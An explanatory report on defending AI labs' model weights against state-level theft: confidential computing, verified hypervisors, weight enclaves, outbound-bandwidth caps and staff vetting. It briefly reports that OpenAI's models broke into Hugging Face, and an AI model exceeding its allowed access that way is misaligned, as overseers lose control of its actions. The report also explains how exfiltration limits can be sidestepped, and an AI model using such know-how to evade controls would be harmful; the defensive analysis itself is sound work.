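RAND's main answer to attackers with many zero-days is to require more independent layers of security. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through each layer. The chance of getting through all of them is 25% with two layers, 6% with four and 0.4% with eight. If better vulnerability search raises the chance for each layer to 80%, those figures become 64%, 41% and 17%, so eight layers would still help a great deal, but far less than before. The calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, which they don't if they share a kernel, as Firecracker and its jailer do.

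Anthropic expects weight theft to become harder to prevent for other reasons too. Labs keep adding computing power from providers with uneven security, and attackers' abilities are improving faster than defences. Stricter customer checks and better protection against distillation also make it harder to get a model's abilities without stealing its weights, which makes theft more attractive.

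## Which parts of an AI lab could be rebuilt, and what would remain exposed

Model weights pass through many layers of a lab's systems. Accelerators, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI, produce the weights during training and read them whenever the model answers a request. The lab's training and serving software runs on top of drivers, a host kernel and often a virtual machine monitor. Employees and suppliers can reach several of these layers directly.

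The most detailed plan for protecting this path against states comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that draws on about 100 specialists from labs, government and data centre companies. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts who spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation. The Task Force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Its first draft therefore focuses on things a lab can't add quickly, such as buildings and chip features.

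The draft leaves most of a lab's software unchanged and puts the model weights behind a few strong barriers. The lab would do its sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. Inside that network, "weight enclaves" would hold the machines that read the weights. Each enclave would be in a single building and run only tested and signed programs, and hardware would limit how fast data could leave. Researchers couldn't write code interactively there. Experiments designed by AI models would run outside the enclave, in confined environments.

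US official guidance is at an earlier stage. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft from July, list the main threats and conclude that AI data centres lack established standards. They leave buildings, staff and most supply-chain questions to other work. The agenda for a NIST workshop the same month included the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (NIST, 2026).

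The table gives the position in early December 2026, as far as public information shows.

| Layer | Clean-slate or verified component | Known use | What a lab still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and firmware | New security chips, confidential computing | Cloud companies sell it | Chip design, factories, closed firmware |
| Accelerator drivers | No verified one known | None | The chipmaker's driver |
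| Host kernel and virtual machine monitor | seL4, Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine | Amazon's Graviton5 servers | Processor, compiler, unproved device code |
| Training and serving software | A few verified libraries | No lab known | Nearly all of it |
| Network exits | Simple enough to verify | Anthropic limits outgoing data, with no known proof | The gateway and every other connection |
| Staff machines | Computers with memory tagging | Unknown | Operating system, browser, the user |
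| People and suppliers | None | Two-person approval at some labs | The people and companies themselves |

### Chips, firmware and confidential computing

Firmware is the low-level software that starts a device and controls its parts. It runs beneath the operating system, so a malicious change to it can survive a complete reinstallation of that system. Guo and Tomlinson count such changes among the most significant threats to AI data centres. They single out the management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart and update a server remotely. An attacker who controls it can change how the server starts, and replacing the host kernel with seL4 would not prevent this.

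The usual defence is a root of trust, a security component that checks the signature on each piece of firmware before it runs. Clean-slate designs exist, but an AI search has already found a flaw in one of them, Caliptra. The check also depends on the signature scheme. If the manufacturer builds the checking key permanently into the chip, a weakness in that scheme, like the one in HAWK, would last as long as the chip.

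Confidential computing protects data while a processor is working on it, whereas ordinary encryption protects data only in storage and on the network. The processor sets up a protected environment and encrypts that environment's data whenever it leaves the chip for main memory, so the operating system, the virtual machine monitor and the data centre's staff can't read it. The processor can also sign a statement of which software it is running, which is called attestation. A lab can withhold the key to its weights until attestation shows that a remote machine is running approved software.

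If all this works, the trusted computing base for secrecy no longer includes the host kernel or the monitor. An attacker who escaped from a guest through a flaw like Januscape would control the host but find only encrypted weights.

In the autumn of 2025, researchers showed that an attacker with physical access to a server can defeat the protected environments of both Intel and AMD. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and two British universities, did this on servers with older DDR4 memory, using a device costing about $50. TEE.fail, from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company, did the same on current DDR5 servers with equipment costing less than $1,000. It also extracted the secret keys used for attestation, so an attacker could pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one, even to software that checks Nvidia's GPUs.

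Chipmakers generally say that confidential computing products are not meant to stop physical attacks, and the SL5 draft lists that exclusion as a gap. A lab that runs its own well-guarded data centre can still use confidential computing against remote attackers. The gap matters more to a lab that rents machines, because it also wants protection from the provider's staff, who are best placed to carry out a physical attack.

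A further weakness is that Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators rely on a protected environment in the server's main processor to isolate memory and check code, so a break there also exposes the accelerator. The SL5 draft calls for accelerators that decrypt the weights internally, block the host from accessing that memory, and encrypt everything they send to other accelerators. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, leaves the main processor out of the trusted computing base, but it is not a commercial product. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) shows that in February the company considered studying whether it could use confidential computing throughout model development. The two research projects it started in April were different ones.

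### Amazon's verified isolation and the drivers nobody can read

Amazon has put a verified component underneath a working commercial cloud. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) describes it as a small Rust program beneath the Nitro Hypervisor, AWS's virtual machine monitor. The engine controls the tables that determine which physical memory each virtual machine can reach. The rest of the hypervisor can change those tables only through the engine and can't read a customer's memory directly. If the engine works, a flaw in the rest of the hypervisor should therefore no longer expose customers' data. In 2026, Saidi announced in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the engine was available on all servers with Amazon's Graviton5 processor.

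Amazon's engineers designed the engine from the start to be proved correct. They proved that the covered operations follow their specification, always finish and never corrupt memory. They also proved integrity and confidentiality. Confidentiality here means roughly that an observer elsewhere on the system can't tell apart two virtual machines that differ only in their private data, except through information that the machine is allowed to release. The models and proofs grew from about 260,000 lines in December 2025 to about 330,000 in 2026.

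The proofs for Nitro so far cover only part of one component, mainly the operations that create, run and shut down a virtual machine, so Saidi is generous in calling it the first formally verified cloud hypervisor. Chong, Dockins and colleagues list PCI device management and emulation of the Arm interrupt controller among the parts still to be verified. These gaps are risky, because Firecracker's 2026 memory flaw was in its PCI code and the ITScape flaw was in KVM's emulation of an interrupt controller.

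The proofs also assume that the processor and the Rust compiler are correct. AI search has found errors in the compiler, though the engine uses a restricted form of Rust that may avoid the unusual code that triggers them. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs. They could then use AI to search the verified engine and an ordinary monitor for flaws with equal effort, a comparison nobody has yet published.

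Even a partial proof about the hypervisor is better than having to take it on trust, which was the only option that Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) gave users of AWS's isolated environments. *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* also warned users to treat the compromise of any component inside an enclave as the compromise of the whole enclave. That warning still applies when the hypervisor has a proof.

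Graviton5 is a general-purpose processor, and no lab seems to have said that the engine protects its weights. AWS says its staff cannot reach data that customers send to an accelerator or GPU, but this is a claim about Nitro's design that the proofs don't establish. Labs are also moving away from the cloud companies' protections. Anthropic added goals for physical security and platform security in October because it is building data centres and running more of its software directly on servers. On such machines, the lab itself has to provide any isolation that the cloud company used to provide.

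The accelerator's driver, which sits above the chips, is usually large and written by the chipmaker. Guo and Tomlinson warn that the complex mix of accelerator hardware, firmware and drivers often lacks adequate monitoring, and that a chip which doesn't clear its memory between jobs can reveal one customer's data to the next. A lab can't verify a driver whose source code it doesn't have. It could put the driver in its own virtual machine, as LionsOS does with Linux drivers, but the driver would still handle the weights. Self-protecting accelerators would solve this problem by giving the driver only encrypted data.

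### The software that trains and serves models

Training and serving software is the hardest layer to rebuild because it is large, comes from many sources and changes constantly. Attackers have already reached it through its suppliers. In December 2022, someone planted a malicious package among the dependencies of PyTorch, a widely used training framework.

Weight enclaves reduce the problem without requiring the software to be rewritten. Only programs that need the weights run inside, and each must be tested and signed first. An attacker who controls the host might still run approved operations in an unapproved order, so that together they leak data that none of them leaks alone. The SL5 draft suggests having the accelerator's firmware check the order, or combining many small operations into a few larger programs and verifying that no sequence of them can leak anything. Such programs have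 a narrow job and would be reasonable candidates for AI-written proofs. The Task Force isn't sure that either approach will be practical for training and research.

By October 2026, Anthropic had built something more modest, a prototype that runs alongside its production systems and checks that a model's answers come from a specific set of weights. This would help reveal an attacker who had secretly altered or replaced the model, but it doesn't keep the weights secret. While building the prototype, Anthropic began signing all the text fragments that pass between its internal systems, and the signatures exposed one rare, harmless error.

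### A limit on outgoing data

Model weights are much larger than most of what a lab needs to send out. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that nobody can memorise terabytes of weights or pass them on in conversation. A limit on the rate of outgoing data therefore makes weights hard to steal while letting most legitimate traffic through, even if the attacker has a zero-day in every other system.

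In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* announced preliminary limits on the rate of outgoing data, intended to make it very hard for an attacker deep inside the company's systems to take the model weights before someone noticed. In its fuller account, Anthropic called the control experimental and a possible step towards keeping weights on networks with no outside connection. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* reports that OpenAI restricts outgoing traffic to protect unreleased weights, which may mean that it blocks destinations rather than capping the rate. SiliconANGLE (2025) adds that OpenAI's internal systems block internet access by default and that the company has disconnected parts of its infrastructure. Neither company seems to have published a figure for its limit.

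The arithmetic is simple. If the weights take up S bytes and at most r bytes can leave each second, a complete copy takes at least S/r seconds. For a model of 2 terabytes:

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy everything | Share copied after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MB per second | 23 days | All |
| 100 kB per second | 231 days | 13% |
| 10 kB per second | 6.3 years | 1.3% |

These times shrink if the attacker can compress the weights or is satisfied with a less precise copy.

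The limit also has to leave room for legitimate use. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second for each user, at about four bytes per token. That is 200 bytes a second, so a limit of 100 kB per second allows 500 simultaneous users and a limit of 1 MB per second allows 5,000. A public service with a million simultaneous users needs 200 MB per second, and at that rate 2 terabytes could leave in under three hours. A thief who used all of that capacity would cut off every customer and be noticed at once, but one who used a tenth of it would need only 28 hours.

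Tight limits therefore suit research and internal use much better than a public chatbot. This fits the Task Force's main case, a lab close to automating AI research, whose most valuable model may be used mostly inside the lab. The SL5 draft proposes saving capacity by removing a model's hidden reasoning from its answers, or by combining results before they leave. It concedes that a lab needs some other protection if the necessary output approaches the size of the weights.

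The limit depends on a gateway that enforces it. Guo and Tomlinson mention such gateways as an option for high-security data centres. A gateway is an unusually good candidate for verification, because its most important property fits on one line. In any period of T seconds,

bytes sent ≤ b + rT

where b is a small allowance for bursts. With r at 100 kB per second and b at 1 MB, no more than about 8.64 GB can leave in a day. By the formula in *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, proving a program of 2,000 lines would take less than one person-year even without AI. The program would need a network driver and an operating system underneath, which seL4 and small drivers like those in LionsOS could provide. Hardware can be simpler still. A link that physically can't carry more than the limit needs no proof about its speed, and the SL5 draft requires hardware to enforce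 the cap.

Even a perfect gateway can't protect the model if data can leave another way. Copying the model out through ten gateways, each limited to 100 kB per second, would take 23 days, but it might take only an afternoon over a forgotten management network. *Proactive Network Verification with 5STARS* presents a system that works out every path a packet can take through a network's current configuration and proves whether two parts of the network are isolated. The system can't detect a hidden radio or a disk in someone's bag. The SL5 draft therefore bans wireless devices and requires shielded rooms. But it also requires labs to move large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted disks, and people have to guard each disk because data could leave on it.

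Defenders also have to notice the theft. A limit of 100 kB per second gives them 231 days to do so, but many advanced intrusions stay hidden for years. Extending that time to three years would require a limit of about 21 kB per second. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that the usual monitoring methods may not cope with the volume of traffic inside a data centre. But at 100 kB per second, only 8.64 GB can leave each day, which is little enough for automated tools to inspect closely. FAI adds that staff may hesitate to stop an attack because doing so may also mean stopping expensive computing work.

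A limit of 100 kB per second does not protect a lab's research methods, because a one-megabyte document describing a new training technique would take only ten seconds to send out.

### Staff machines, people and suppliers

Employees' computers run browsers, mail programs and other legacy software that is exposed to hostile input all day. Newer machines have protections such as Apple's memory tagging, but labs mostly try to limit what a compromised laptop can do. Anthropic allows only approved programs to run on its machines. Its employees need a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval to access model weights, and the access expires automatically. OpenAI also requires several people to approve access.

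The Task Force would divide staff into five levels of sensitivity, with deeper checks and closer monitoring at each level. Only people at the top level could enter the protected areas without an escort, and even they could not go in alone. The Task Force calls this the best private companies can do without government clearances, but leaves open whether it is enough against a state. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may restrict the monitoring, and nobody has settled how to vet foreign citizens to the same standard.

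Labs can't rebuild their suppliers either. A spy who alters a chip during manufacture can add a backdoor that bypasses every protection built on top of it. The SL5 draft calls for physical inspection, including X-rays, and for two encryption devices from different manufacturers on each link between sites, so that an attacker has to defeat both. Labs also get training data from outside, and someone may have planted material in it to make a model misbehave. The draft calls for screening all outside data but says that no current method reliably catches such material from a sophisticated attacker.

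### Whether a lab should rebuild

A lab has advantages over the projects that struggled to replace old software. Ubuntu's Rust tools had to reproduce decades of behaviour that unknown scripts relied on. A weight enclave has few users, all at the lab or its partners, so the lab can change the programs on both sides of an interface and drop any feature it doesn't need. Few people adopted miTLS, a verified web encryption program, but adoption would have been easier if one company had controlled every program that used it.

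Labs also have the money. seL4's proof took about 20 person-years, which would cost $10 million at an assumed $500,000 per person-year. That is about 5% of the reported cost of training Gemini Ultra. Since a lab can't recall stolen weights, preventing even one theft could repay the expense many times over, even though other people would bear much of the harm.

The most serious objection is that security slows a lab down while its rivals keep going. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one such slowdown. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI isolated its research programs more strictly, removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back permanent access rights. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and many jobs were still on hold in mid-August. Monitoring the models used about 20% as much computing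 power as the monitored work. However, OpenAI was tightening an existing system in a hurry, and building the barriers in from the start might have been less disruptive.

Isolating an AI lab's networks looks more practical than it did in May 2026, at least for running models. At that time, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, which is when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security, begun putting some of the controls into production and planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". It had done little on the matching physical security. Training across several sites may be much harder to isolate, because under the SL5 draft, labs would have to carry large updates between buildings on disks.

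AWS engineers found that fixing the bugs exposed by verification often made programs faster, and that a proof gave them the confidence to try optimisations they would otherwise have thought too risky. These benefits are greatest for components that stay in use for years. A training program that researchers change every day would need a new proof after each change.

Much of a lab's code changes that quickly, and there is far too much of it to rebuild or verify. But the churn claim applies much less to the gateway, the isolation engine and the firmware that checks signatures, because their owners seldom have reason to change them. A few thousand lines of code in the right place can also limit the damage from a flaw in the millions of lines behind them.

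Closed accelerator software is harder to avoid. As important customers, labs can ask chipmakers for documentation, source code or chips whose security doesn't depend on the driver. Companies that design their own accelerators, such as Google and Amazon, can change the hardware and software themselves. Others will have to wait, since new security features take years to get into a chip.

Attackers can also target people instead of software. Better code won't stop a bribe, but it can limit what a bribed employee can do. In a lab with ordinary access controls, one corrupt administrator may be able to copy the weights overnight. If access requires two people and outbound bandwidth is too limited to copy the weights out quickly, the attacker has to recruit several employees or keep the theft hidden for months. Recruiting people is also slow and risky, while a software attack can run against many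 targets at once. But a lab that spent its whole budget on verified software and neglected vetting would mostly have shifted attacks from its software to its staff.

Faster patching costs less than rebuilding and helps every layer, so labs need it whatever else they do. But it fixes only reported flaws, and a state that knows of an unreported one needs just one successful copy. Stricter isolation also works against unknown flaws and lets a lab keep its existing software. Its weak point is the barrier itself, which in most labs is presumably legacy software, such as a Linux kernel, a firewall or a shared proxy.

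The most promising course is therefore to isolate the old software and rebuild only the barriers. Within months, a lab can cut unnecessary connections and require two-person approval. A small verified gateway could follow within a year or so. Amazon's engine shows that verified isolation between virtual machines is possible at commercial scale. Self-protecting accelerators will take longest, so labs that want them by 2028 or 2029 have to negotiate with chipmakers now.
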